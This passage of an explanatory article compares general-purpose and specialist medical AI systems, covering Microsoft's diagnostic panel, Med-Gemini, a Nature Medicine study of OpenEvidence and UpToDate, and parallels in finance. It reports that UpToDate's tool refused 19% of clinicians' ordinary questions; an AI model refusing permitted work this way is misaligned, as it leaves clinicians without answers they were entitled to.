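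After a debate, the panel asks questions, orders tests or, if it is certain enough, commits to a diagnosis. It debates again when it gets new findings. In one version, the program estimates the price of the tests before ordering them, and the panel can cancel some to stay within a budget. In another, several panels work on the same case and a final panel chooses the best diagnosis, much as Medprompt combined several answers.

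One patient in the hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Without the panel, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. In the first round with the panel, the same model considered poisons available in the hospital. It asked about hand sanitizer, the patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed the diagnosis. The total cost was $795.

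### How much did the panel add?

Across the whole test, the panel saved more money than it corrected diagnoses. The 2026 results come from a version of the study that *Science* published on October 22, 2026, as reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026):

| Model and method | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone (2025) | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with the panel | 81.9% | $4,735 |
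| o3 with the panel and a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 with several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| GPT-5 alone (2026) | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| GPT-5 with the panel | 83.2% | $5,430 |

The panel gave o3 only about ten more correct diagnoses out of 304, which was not statistically significant, but it significantly cut costs, by 40%. Using several panels significantly raised o3's accuracy, which fits the earlier finding that combining several attempts still helps a reasoning model. For GPT-5, a single panel added about 13 correct diagnoses.

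The panel helped weaker models more. Nori and colleagues tried it with models from six families, including Gemini, Claude and Llama, and accuracy rose by an average of 11 points. Only o3 and o4-mini, both OpenAI reasoning models, showed no significant gain. The team thought the panel gave weaker models a structure they could not supply themselves, while o3 had less to gain because it already scored so high.

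Changing the model raised accuracy far more than adding the panel did. With the same simple prompt, GPT-4o diagnosed 49.3% of cases correctly and o3 78.6%, a difference of 29 percentage points, while adding the panel to o3 gained only 3 more. Сизов's (2026) Ukrainian report on the *Science* paper, *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, also attributes much of the improvement to stronger underlying models, with the best results coming from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

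The panel may also account for less of the savings than it seems to. The simple prompt told each model to make sure it asked enough questions and ordered enough tests to reach a diagnosis, but didn't mention money, whereas MAI-DxO has a role devoted to saving it. Adding a sentence that asked o3 to avoid unnecessary tests might have achieved some of the same savings, but the main comparison doesn't include such a prompt.

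### Was the comparison with doctors fair?

The 2025 paper reported that MAI-DxO was four times as accurate as doctors. The doctors were 21 generalists from the United States and Britain, 17 in primary care, with a median of 12 years of experience. They worked alone through a text chat on the 56 most recent cases, with no time limit. On average they spent 11.8 minutes on a case and ordered about seven tests. Their average accuracy was 19.9%, and the best doctor reached 41%.

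Nori and colleagues barred the doctors from using search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information, because the cases are online and a search could have found the answer. But doctors look things up in ordinary practice, so the rule made the comparison less realistic. In the *Science* version, doctors who could use textbooks and the internet scored about 36%, and those who could not scored about 22%. MAI-DxO's advantage shrank from four times the doctors' score to a little over twice.

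GPT-5 accounted for almost all of the remaining gap. On its own, it scored about 43 points higher than the doctors with reference material, and the panel added another four. The result is therefore much better evidence that general models can work through a difficult case than that they need this scaffold to do it.

The choice of doctors also favored the AI system. A generalist would normally refer cases like these to a specialist, and Сизов notes that the comparison included no specialists or teams of doctors. Nori and colleagues acknowledged that no single doctor could be expected to master such a range of diseases, and they asked whether an AI system should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital team.

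Using AI models as gatekeeper and judge could also bias the results, especially since o3 was both the judge and the model being judged. The team checked and found little sign of this. Doctors reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and flagged eight, none of which had given away a diagnosis. Other doctors regraded 112 diagnoses, half from MAI-DxO and half from people, and disagreed with the judge on five. In four of those, they thought the judge had been too strict.

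A more serious limitation is that none of the patients in the journal's cases was healthy or had a harmless complaint that would pass without treatment. A system that looked for rare diseases in everyone would do well on this test but could harm patients in a clinic through false alarms and needless biopsies. Nori and colleagues acknowledged that they could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in someone who did not have it.

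The *Science* version added 325 cases based on emergency room records, which should be closer to ordinary practice. According to 凤凰网, MAI-DxO diagnosed about 80% of them correctly and the doctors about 47%. The doctors had done worse on the journal's cases.

The system can cost more or less than a doctor, depending on the version. Doctors with reference material spent an average of $4,725 on each journal case, compared with $5,430 for GPT-5 with the standard panel. A budgeted version of MAI-DxO cost $2,241 per case and was still right 80.9% of the time. These sums cover visits and tests at US list prices, but not the pain, risk and delay that a test can involve. Running the model cost very little by comparison, at about 15 cents a case for o3.

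No real patients took part in either version of the test. Microsoft plans to try MAI-DxO next in the emergency department waiting room at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will describe their problems directly to the system, and researchers will compare how it prioritizes them for care with clinicians' independent assessments.

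## Have specialist medical systems regained the lead since?

Specialist systems have taken the top MedQA score again, but only by small margins. Google's Med-Gemini led GPT-4 with Medprompt by about 12 questions in April 2024. In September 2026, OpenEvidence reported a perfect score on a set about half the size, and three general models scored above 99% on the same questions. Between those dates, an independent study found that general models beat two widely used specialist tools on exam questions and in doctors' blind ratings. Specialist systems have a stronger case for leading on tasks that depend on material general models have not seen, such as hospital records, and on one test of clinical safety.

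### Med-Gemini and web search

The version of Med-Gemini that scored 91.1% on MedQA started as Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the general model that had competed with GPT-4 on MMLU a few months earlier. MedQA's practice questions come with an official answer but no reasoning. In *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, Google's researchers argued that models trained on such questions, including their own Med-PaLM 2, still reasoned poorly. They therefore had the new model write its own training material:

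1. The researchers prepared five worked solutions that used only the question and five that also quoted web search results.
2. With these examples in its prompt, the model worked through the practice questions both ways.
3. The researchers discarded every solution that reached a wrong answer.
4. They fine-tuned the model on the remaining solutions, then returned to step 2 with the improved model until its performance stopped rising.

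Medprompt's preparation phase had used almost the same second and third steps, but without fine-tuning. Google also trained the model on 260 expert answers to consumer health questions and 65 clinicians' summaries of medical notes. The model's self-written solutions added 3.2 points to its MedQA score.

Web search added more. For each test question, the model first wrote several answers, and a program measured how much they disagreed by calculating their entropy:

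H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the share of answers that chose a given option. For ten answers, H is 0 if all chose the same option, 0.47 if they split nine to one, and 1 if they split evenly between two options. When H was above a set threshold, the model wrote three search queries to help resolve the disagreement. The program added the results to the prompt, and the model answered the question again. Google used four rounds of this on MedQA.

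Web searches raised Med-Gemini's score from 87.2% to 91.1%, or by about 50 questions. Without them, it was about 38 questions behind GPT-4 with Medprompt, which could not search the web. With them, it led by 0.9 ± 2.3 points, too little to show which system was better. Google had trained Med-Gemini to search well, so some of the gain may be due to fine-tuning. But a general model can use a search engine too, and Google did not compare Med-Gemini with GPT-4 using the same searches. Five months later, o1-preview scored 94.9% with a plain prompt and no search.

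### Two specialist tools against three general models

Competition then shifted from specialist models to specialist tools. OpenEvidence offers doctors a free AI search engine that draws its answers from medical journals. UpToDate Expert AI is a similar product from the publisher of UpToDate, a long-established clinical reference. Neither company has published its tool's underlying model or training, so outsiders cannot tell how much each tool relies on a medically trained model rather than a general model with a good search engine.

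In July 2023, four months before Medprompt, OpenEvidence (2023) announced that its system was the first to score above 90% on the USMLE. In August 2025 it claimed 100%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model*. GPT-5, a general model, had scored 97%, according to Discoveries in Health Policy's *OpenEvidence (AI for Docs) Gets 100% on US Medical Licensing Exam* (2025).

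An independent test had different results. On June 12, 2026, *Nature Medicine* published *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, by Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin. They compared the two tools with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all with web search on. The test used 500 random MedQA questions, 500 HealthBench items, and 100 questions that clinicians had sent to NYU Langone's internal chatbot during their work.

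For the real questions, the team also tested Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above ordinary search results. Twelve US doctors rated the answers without knowing which system had written them. Three doctors scored each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. The exam and HealthBench scores here are those in TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*:

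| System | Type | MedQA | HealthBench (out of 100) | Doctors' average rating (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General model | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | General model | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | General model | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | General search summary | – | – | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | Specialist tool | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | Specialist tool | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

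Some of the gaps in the table could be due to chance. Claude answered three more MedQA questions correctly than OpenEvidence and nine more than UpToDate, but on 500 questions the margin of error for such differences is nearly four percentage points, or about 19 questions. GPT-5.2 led OpenEvidence by 23 questions and Gemini led it by 39, so chance is a less likely explanation for those gaps.

The doctors rated the general models higher than the two tools and Google's AI Overview. Differences within each of these two groups were not statistically significant, so OpenEvidence's answers were not rated significantly higher than Google's free search summaries. Each of the 12 doctors ranked the general models above the two tools.

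The doctors agreed much less about single answers. Their agreement was between 0.10 and 0.20 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect, although most disagreements were by one point. The averages are more reliable than any individual rating because they draw on 1,800 assessments.

The systems also did not differ significantly in how often the doctors flagged harmful content or invented facts, so the specialist tools were not measurably safer. However, 100 questions are too few to detect a rare but serious error.

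OpenEvidence scored lowest on clarity, at 2.84. Vishwanath and colleagues concluded that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge. If the overall rating is a simple average of the four categories, OpenEvidence averaged about 3.37 on the other three, so poor clarity explains part of the gap but probably not all of it.

UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the questions, while OpenEvidence and the general models refused 1% to 3%. Google's AI Overview refused 6%, which was not significantly different from UpToDate's rate. How the doctors scored refusals could greatly affect UpToDate's average. If each refusal received a 2, the answers UpToDate did give would average about 3.44, not far below Claude's 3.52. A refusal may also be the right response when a tool finds no good evidence.

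### What the referees objected to

*Nature Medicine* published the referees' reports with the paper. One referee thought the first version had "fundamental flaws", above all in its use of HealthBench. OpenAI had created HealthBench, its GPT-5 was one of the top systems, and another OpenAI model graded the answers without a doctor checking any of the grades.

Vishwanath and colleagues responded by adding the 100 real questions and ratings from the blinded doctors. They also replaced the single grader with a majority vote by GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. But these were the same three general models being tested, and the referee answered that some circularity remained and that the doctors' ratings should be the main evidence. That seems right. The general models' largest leads, of 14 points or more, were on HealthBench, and those leads are also the hardest to trust.

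The referee also objected that the researchers had sent questions to the general models through a programming interface but had typed them into the specialist tools' websites. A website can add hidden instructions or limit the length of an answer. The researchers said they had no choice because the specialist tools offered no programming interface, and they listed this as a limitation.

The dates of the tests may also have mattered. The team ran all three general models in February 2026, but it questioned OpenEvidence in September 2025 and again in February, and UpToDate in November and again in February. The tools' exam answers probably date from the fall, because the team submitted the first version of its paper on December 1, before it added the real questions. If so, the general models in the published comparison were several months newer, though the doctors probably rated answers from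 the same month.

Contamination was another concern, because MedQA and HealthBench are both public. But the general models also beat the tools on the real questions, which had never been public, so contamination cannot explain the whole result. The real questions may have favored the general models in another way, because every one came from a clinician who had chosen to ask a GPT chatbot. People may ask a reference tool different questions, such as the correct dose of a drug, and the study did not sample those.

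The published version makes a narrower claim than the first version. The researchers removed statistical tests that had treated two tools and three models as representative of their kinds. They also dropped a prediction that the distinction between clinical and general models might become "increasingly artificial", and wrote that general ability may outweigh medical tuning "for particular tasks". The researchers could not say why the tools did worse, because the tools' designs are secret.

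### How the companies responded

Spichak (2026) reported in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence asked *Nature Medicine* to retract the paper and called for a public apology. The company alleged "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest". It said the researchers had asked for access to its technology to build a competing product for their hospital, and that the paper appeared after it refused. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its interests according to the journal's rules. Whether or not the allegation is accurate, the doctors rated the answers without knowing which system had produced them.

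OpenEvidence's founder, Daniel Nadler, also said that using public tests was intellectually dishonest because the general models could have trained on them. But a specialist system can train on public questions too, and OpenEvidence had advertised its own exam scores since 2023. Vishwanath and colleagues pointed out in their reply to the referees that makers of clinical tools publish scores on such tests themselves.

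UpToDate's objections are harder to answer. The company complained that the sample was small, that nobody could reproduce the study, and that it had no rigorous clinical standard for a correct answer. The researchers had published their rating guide and some sample questions but not all 100, so another group cannot repeat the ratings.

Two outside experts, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT and Adam Rodman of the Shapiro Center for Research and Education, told Spichak that the real questions were the most convincing part of the study. Ghassemi added that doctors' overall ratings would tend to favor general models because they write more fluently. A later preprint found that OpenEvidence outperformed general models. But OpenEvidence helped design and carry out the preprint's data collection and paid the doctors who rated the answers, so that study does not settle the dispute either.

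OpenEvidence announced a perfect USMLE score in August 2025, but in the study its public tool missed 52 of the 500 MedQA questions. Google's recheck found problems with about 7% of MedQA, or around 37 questions in a sample of this size. Even if OpenEvidence had missed all of those, about 15 errors would remain. The company may have used different questions for its announcement, or a slower and more capable model than the one it offered to doctors.

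### A perfect score on 660 questions

In September 2026, OpenEvidence announced four new models. It described the most advanced of them, Darwin, as the first AI model to achieve a perfect score on MedQA. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* gives the company's results for Darwin and three general models. The middle column converts the percentages into numbers of questions:

| Model | Correct answers out of 660 | Score |
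|---|---|---|
| Darwin | 660 | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 658 | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 655 | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 654 | 99.1% |

Darwin beat Claude by two questions. If the two models were equally good and disagreed on only two questions, Darwin would get both right a quarter of the time. The equivalent chance is about 3% for Gemini's five errors and under 2% for GPT's six. The results therefore suggest that Darwin was slightly better than Gemini and GPT on these questions, but they don't show whether it was better than Claude.

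MedQA's US test set has 1,273 questions, nearly twice the 660 that OpenEvidence used. The choice of questions matters because Google's recheck found that about 2.9% of the original official answers are probably wrong. If the 660 were a random sample scored with the original answer key, about 19 of their official answers would be wrong. Darwin would have had to give the same wrong answer on all 19 to score 100%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which missed six questions, would have had to do so on at least 13.

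The 660 questions more likely came from a cleaned version of MedQA, with the faulty questions removed or their answers corrected. In that case, a perfect score is possible through medical knowledge alone, and the general models' few misses are probably real mistakes. If OpenEvidence used the original answer key, the scores would instead suggest that all four models had learned MedQA's mistakes, most likely from training data that included the questions. Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI* specifies which key OpenEvidence used.

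A score on 660 selected questions also cannot be compared directly with Medprompt's 90.2% on all 1,273. By this point, MedQA could hardly distinguish the best systems. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM MedQA*, an entry in a database of model results, marks its version of the test as saturated.

OpenEvidence also claimed first place for Darwin on three other tests, where there was more room for improvement. According to Fierce Healthcare, Darwin scored 72.8% on MedXpertQA, the harder exam set on which the larger MedGemma scored 25.7%. It also scored 82.7% on HealthBench Professional and 87.2% on NOHARM, a test of clinical safety. These results are better evidence for a specialist lead than two more correct answers on MedQA. However, only approved partners and academic researchers can use Darwin so far.

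### Where specialists have the stronger case

If specialist models have a lasting advantage, it probably comes from training on a hospital's own records. Jiang and colleagues (2025) make this case in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, which Vishwanath and colleagues cite as the view opposing theirs. Patient records are private, so the companies that build general models have much less chance to train on them than on textbooks and exam questions. According to TechTarget, the NYU team suggested that hospitals develop models trained on their own data and use general models alongside them for less sensitive tasks.

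Earlier experiments support the idea. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) compared models trained on hospital notes with general models trained using similar computing power. The hospital-trained models were better at interpreting notes. They were also competitive with BioMedLM (then called PubMedGPT), a much larger model trained on research papers. BioMedLM had set a record on MedQA, but its skill at exam questions did not carry over to reading doctors' notes, which are a very different kind of text.

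The same study found that a smaller hospital-trained model could match a larger general one and cost less each time it ran. The savings would cover the cost of training it from scratch after about 40 billion tokens of use, or 40 million notes of 1,000 tokens each. But these experiments predate GPT-4, and today's general models are far more capable than the ones tested. The experiments show why private records could give specialist models an advantage, but they don't measure how large that advantage is now.

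Specialist systems may also have an advantage on medical images and video, as MedGemma 1.5's lead over Gemini 3 Pro on tissue images suggests. An even narrower system can beat a broad medical model. In 2024, Google tested how well a version of Med-Gemini could judge, from videos of keyhole gallbladder surgery, whether the surgeon had a clear enough view of the duct and artery to avoid injuring the patient. *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* reports an accuracy of 55.2% for Med-Gemini and 67.0% for ResNet3D, a conventional video-recognition network.

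NOHARM, the safety test on which Darwin scored 87.2%, is the clearest example of specialist tools leading on questions that resemble ordinary practice. Its cases come from written consultations in which doctors at Stanford Health Care asked specialists for advice. *A new medical AI study found the same flaw in OpenEvidence* (Lazarus, 2026) describes 1,100 real cases and about 13,000 assessments by doctors. But according to AMBOSS, a company with a competing tool, only 100 of the cases are real, and the other 1,000 are modified versions that test whether a system's advice stays consistent.

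One of the *Nature Medicine* referees pointed out that a specialist system very narrowly beat the best general model in an early version of NOHARM. In July 2026, Doximity Ask, an assistant sold to health systems, came first in a comparison that included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Nadler told Lazarus that a rigorous study would not have let an AI system retake the test. AMBOSS says its own tool, LiSA, is more accurate and complete than every other clinical tool tested, including Doximity Ask. In September, OpenEvidence claimed the lead for Darwin.

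The rival claims come from different dates and possibly different measures, so they don't establish which specialist tool is best. But they suggest that specialist tools can match or slightly exceed the leading general models on this kind of work. NOHARM also measures harmful omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test, which a multiple-choice exam like MedQA mostly can't do because it always lists the right answer. Omissions made up 76.6% of harmful errors across all the systems Lazarus describes.

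Specialist tools may also be more cautious. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, found that OpenEvidence tended to err on the side of caution when judging how urgently patients needed care. In an earlier study, ChatGPT Health had underestimated 52% of emergencies. The two products were not tested side by side, and ChatGPT Health is also a health product, though built for patients instead of doctors. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how a company designs a product than of whether medical training helps.

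Doctors also value a tool that lets them check its sources. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined all 4,979 references that OpenEvidence gave in response to 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. The study did not test whether the references supported OpenEvidence's claims.

Fierce Healthcare reports that OpenEvidence has licensed US cancer treatment guidelines and is adding OncoKB, Memorial Sloan Kettering's database of which genetic changes in a tumor should affect treatment. Such material can improve a specialist tool's answers even if its underlying model is no better than a general one. A general model with a license to the same database might do just as well.

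Some doctors use both kinds of system. Rodman told Spichak that he looks up simple facts, such as a drug dose, in OpenEvidence and uses a general model for a second opinion on difficult cases. Ghassemi said there was not yet enough evidence that either kind improves patients' health.

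## What does the episode show about how soon general models overtake specialists?

The time general models took to overtake Google's medical specialists on MedQA ranges from none to about a year, depending on which results are compared. By the best published scores, Med-PaLM 2 led for about six and a half months. In finance, GPT-4 was already public when an expensive specialist model appeared, and it beat that model on most of the tests they shared. In chess, specialist programs were still far ahead of general language models in tests from 2025 and 2026.

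### How long did the specialists lead?

To calculate a lag, one has to choose which specialist result starts the clock, which general result stops it, and whether the two need similar prompts. These are the main options for MedQA:

| Specialist result | General result that beat it | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Med-PaLM, 67.2% (December 26, 2022) | Flan-PaLM, 67.6% (same paper) | None |
| Med-PaLM, 67.2% (December 26, 2022) | GPT-4, plain prompt, 81.4% (March 20, 2023) | 84 days |
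| Med-PaLM 2 as announced, 85% (March 14, 2023) | GPT-4-base, plain prompt, 86.1% (April 12, 2023) | 29 days |
| Med-PaLM 2 as announced, 85% (March 14, 2023) | GPT-4, Medprompt, 90.2% (November 28, 2023) | 259 days |
| Med-PaLM 2 as published, 86.5% (May 16, 2023) | GPT-4, Medprompt, 90.2% (November 28, 2023) | 196 days |
| Med-PaLM 2 as published, 86.5% (May 16, 2023) | GPT-4o, plain examples, about 88% (released May 2024) | About a year |
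| Med-PaLM 2, plain prompt, 79.7% (May 16, 2023) | GPT-4, plain prompt, 81.4% (March 20, 2023) | Specialist never led |
| Med-Gemini with web search, 91.1% (April 2024) | o1-preview, plain prompt, 94.9% (September 2024) | About five months |

The 84-day figure is easy to misread because GPT-4 overtook a model that already had a much better successor. Google had announced Med-PaLM 2 six days before the Microsoft team published GPT-4's score, and only 78 days after announcing the first Med-PaLM.

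The 196-day figure measures only how long Google's best published score stood. It depends partly on when each team published and how much effort it had put into prompting. Public general models took longer to beat 86.5% without elaborate prompting, but did so by the release of GPT-4o at the latest.

The scores with plain prompts are the most relevant to whether medical training had produced a better model than GPT-4, and Med-PaLM 2 never led on those. GPT-4's score came out 57 days before Med-PaLM 2's and was higher, though the difference between the scores was small enough to be due to chance.

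The lags are also much longer between kinds of model than between individual models. Small models with biomedical training had the best MedQA scores from the test's release in 2020 until July 2022, when InstructGPT narrowly passed the best of those it was compared with. That lead lasted about two years and later ones lasted months, although four or five cases are too few to establish a trend.

### How much can a plain prompt hide?

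Some people conclude from Medprompt that a published score understates what a model can do until someone prompts it well. Medprompt came 253 days after GPT-4's plain score of 81.4%, even though the method's main ingredients had been in the research literature since 2022. But Medprompt ran on GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had released only 22 days earlier, so the delay for that model was much shorter.

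A way to measure such hidden ability comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed techniques that improve a model after its initial training, including prompting, voting, tools and fine-tuning. A gain of five points on one test may be harder to achieve than a gain of ten on another, so they converted the gains into a common unit, training compute, which is the amount of calculation used to train a model. The conversion has four steps:

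1. Take a model trained with compute C and measure its score without the technique.
2. Measure its score with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the compute needed to train a model that reaches the higher score without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C. The result is the compute-equivalent gain.

For example, chain-of-thought prompting improved the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM on math word problems more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter version did. Google had trained both versions on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about nine times as much compute. The compute-equivalent gain from the prompting was therefore about 9.

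Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues examined had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Which of two models scores higher can therefore depend on how people use them. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-3.5 outscored GPT-4 when GPT-4 had only a plain prompt and GPT-3.5 ran inside a program that let it test its code and explore alternatives. GPT-4 had probably taken ten times as much compute to train, but the program made GPT-3.5 about 80 times as expensive to run.

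The gains vary greatly from test to test and are small on exam-style questions. Davidson and colleagues used newer data to re-estimate the gain from chains of thought, and on MMLU it was equivalent to only 1.2 times as much training compute. They warned that researchers may report the tests on which their technique does best. A high figure can also mean that extra training compute does little on that test, so even a small improvement looks equivalent to a huge training run.

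The same approach gives a rough figure for MedQA. Flan-PaLM scored 46.1% with 62 billion parameters and 60.3% with 540 billion. If scores rise in a straight line each time compute is multiplied by the same amount, ten times the compute adds 15.1 points. Voting over chains of thought added 7.3 points to the largest model's score, so its compute-equivalent gain was:

10^(7.3 / 15.1) ≈ 3.0

For Medprompt, the best available comparison is between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which scored 53.6% and 81.4% with similar plain prompts. If GPT-4 took ten times the training compute and scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, Medprompt's gain of about 6.3 points was equivalent to only 1.7 times the compute. But the last few points on a test are the hardest to get, and an S-shaped curve that levels off at 100% gives 2.7 times. Medprompt therefore helped about as much as training GPT-4 with perhaps two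 or three times the compute, which is useful but well below most of the gains in the review.

Training models to reason seems to have helped more. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by the research group Epoch AI, compared o1 with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. On a set of difficult science questions, o1's gain over GPT-4o was equivalent to the gain from using about nine times the training compute. Estimates for other pairs of models ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a middle value of about 10. About a tenth of the tests showed essentially no improvement. These figures are very uncertain, partly because reasoning models also do more computation for each answer.

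Training models to reason also reduced how much better prompt wording can raise their scores. In *ReasonLab* (2026), a controlled comparison of prompts for multiple-choice questions, five techniques each added between 3.9 and 4.7 points compared with asking the question directly. They ranged from a single clause giving the model a role to a procedure that had it write three worked examples first, yet none was clearly better than the others. Two other techniques, which did not lead the model to reason, brought no improvement. The five gave no benefit on models that already reason by default. Most likely, all five helped by making the model reason before answering.

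A program around the model can still help a lot when it supplies new information. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tested models on obscure programming languages. When GPT-5.4 could run its code and see the errors, it solved 11.2% of the problems in one of these languages, Befunge-98, about ten times its score without this help. Adding written criticism from a model didn't help further, so the improvement seems to have come from the results of running the code.

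It is debatable whether such gains reveal an ability the model already had. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) argues that a model may be able to carry out every step of a procedure but not the whole procedure by itself. In that case, the program calling the model adds an ability by storing results and choosing the next prompt. Medprompt probably both revealed existing ability and added to it, since GPT-4 wrote the reasoning but the program chose the examples and counted the votes.

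Which explanation is right makes little difference to anyone testing a model for dangerous abilities. Davidson and colleagues recommended testing with the best techniques available and treating the result as a lower bound, since outsiders may find better techniques later. They also suggested a safety buffer, with protective measures starting before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. The GPT-4 results support this advice, because training GPT-4 cost tens of millions of dollars in compute, but anyone with access to it and a set of solved questions could have built Medprompt.

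### Do general models simply improve faster?

A second explanation for specialists' short leads is that each specialist is built on one general model, which better ones soon replace. People often support this with *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) wrote that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He argued that building researchers' knowledge of a subject into a system helps at first, but that methods that can use more computation eventually perform better as computing gets cheaper.

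Sutton gave four main examples. In 1997, a chess computer that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game. Search and learning from self-play had similar success in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes.

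"The Bitter Lesson" is about general methods, whereas GPT-4 and the specialist medical models differed in how general their training data was. The computer that beat Kasparov, one of the essay's examples, was itself a specialist because it could play only chess. Med-PaLM 2 had also learned from data at scale, not from handwritten medical rules, so the essay's argument doesn't imply that GPT-4 would beat it. The argument fits the next stage better, when o1-preview's learned reasoning outperformed the steps that Microsoft's researchers had designed for Medprompt.

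Estimates of how quickly general models improve are more directly relevant. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates how much less training compute developers need each year to reach the same level of ability. Its central estimate is a tenfold reduction, with an 80% range of twofold to 50-fold. An older estimate was threefold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, gives a range of 16-fold to 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025.

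With these rates, one can calculate how long a specialist that never changes should stay ahead. If its special training is worth E times the compute, and general models need g times less compute each year, the lead lasts:

years = log(E) / log(g)

Two realistic values for E come from Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google trained further on scientific papers. Davidson and colleagues put its compute-equivalent gain at about 5 on easier science and math tests and at more than 67 on harder math.

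| Value of the special training | Lead at 3× a year | Lead at 10× a year | Lead at 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times the compute | 18 months | 8 months | 5 months |
| 67 times the compute | 46 months | 22 months | 12 months |

Med-PaLM 2's 196-day lead would be consistent with a modest advantage and rapid general progress. But the formula assumes that each new general model uses the same amount of compute, and larger training runs would shorten the lead. The rates are also rough, since the estimates Epoch AI collected range from 1.1 to 300 times a year.

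The calculation also suggests that Medprompt saved about three to five months of general progress, since its gain was worth 1.7 to 2.7 times the compute and general progress is worth about ten times the compute each year. This is close to the actual gap of about half a year between Medprompt beating Med-PaLM 2's score and GPT-4o doing so with plain examples. A general model would probably have taken the record in 2024 even without Medprompt.

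### Can specialists be rebuilt?

Developers can rebuild a specialist on a newer general model. Google moved its medical training from PaLM to PaLM 2, and the reported score rose from 67.2% to 85% in 78 days. Singhal and colleagues called this approach the "best of both worlds" because it combined the latest general model with medical data. If the same training keeps adding the same advantage, each new specialist should beat the general model it is built on, however fast general models improve.

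Rebuilding a specialist by fine-tuning can also take little compute. In the review by Davidson and colleagues, fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute of the original training, though Minerva took about 10%. Rebuilding a specialist trained from scratch, like BioMedLM, means repeating the whole training process.

The reply has two weaknesses. First, a developer needs access to the best general model. Google could build on PaLM 2 because it owned it, but a hospital that wanted to do the same with GPT-4 depended on OpenAI. Second, special training can help less as general models learn more of the same material, as seems to have happened with models trained on medical papers. Rebuilding can still be worthwhile, though, because training on exam questions with worked answers has continued to produce larger gains in some models.

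The line between general and specialist models is also less clear than it was in 2023. Epoch AI argues that better data explains much of the recent progress in general models. Developers now spend billions of dollars on data, some of it artificial text aimed at particular tasks. A general model may therefore improve at medicine partly because its developer has given it specialist training in medicine and many other fields.

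### The same contest in finance

The closest parallel to Med-PaLM 2 is BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model that the financial data company Bloomberg introduced in March 2023. According to *BloombergGPT* (2023), about 51% of its training text, or 363 billion tokens, was financial. Most of that came from the web, and Bloomberg's own material made up only 0.7% of all the training text. *FinGPT* (2023) put its training cost at $2.67 million and warned that such a model could quickly go out of date because markets change.

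GPT-4 became public the same month, so BloombergGPT never had a period without this competitor. The comparison came from Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, which first appeared in May and whose results use the versions of GPT-4 and ChatGPT available on July 7. They also included small models fine-tuned for a single task. The scores are accuracy for the two question-answering tests and F1, which combines missed and false answers, for the others:

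| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model tuned for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of financial news | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Tone toward a particular company or topic | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |
| Identifying relations in company filings | – | 46.9 | 56.3 |
| Questions about financial reports | – | 78.0 | 68.9 |
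| Questions in a conversation about reports | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tests that both models took. It led by 33 points at answering conversational questions about reports, which requires arithmetic with figures from financial tables. BloombergGPT did better only at finding names, on a test with just 98 samples, and GPT-NeoX, an older general model, matched it there with a score of 61.0.

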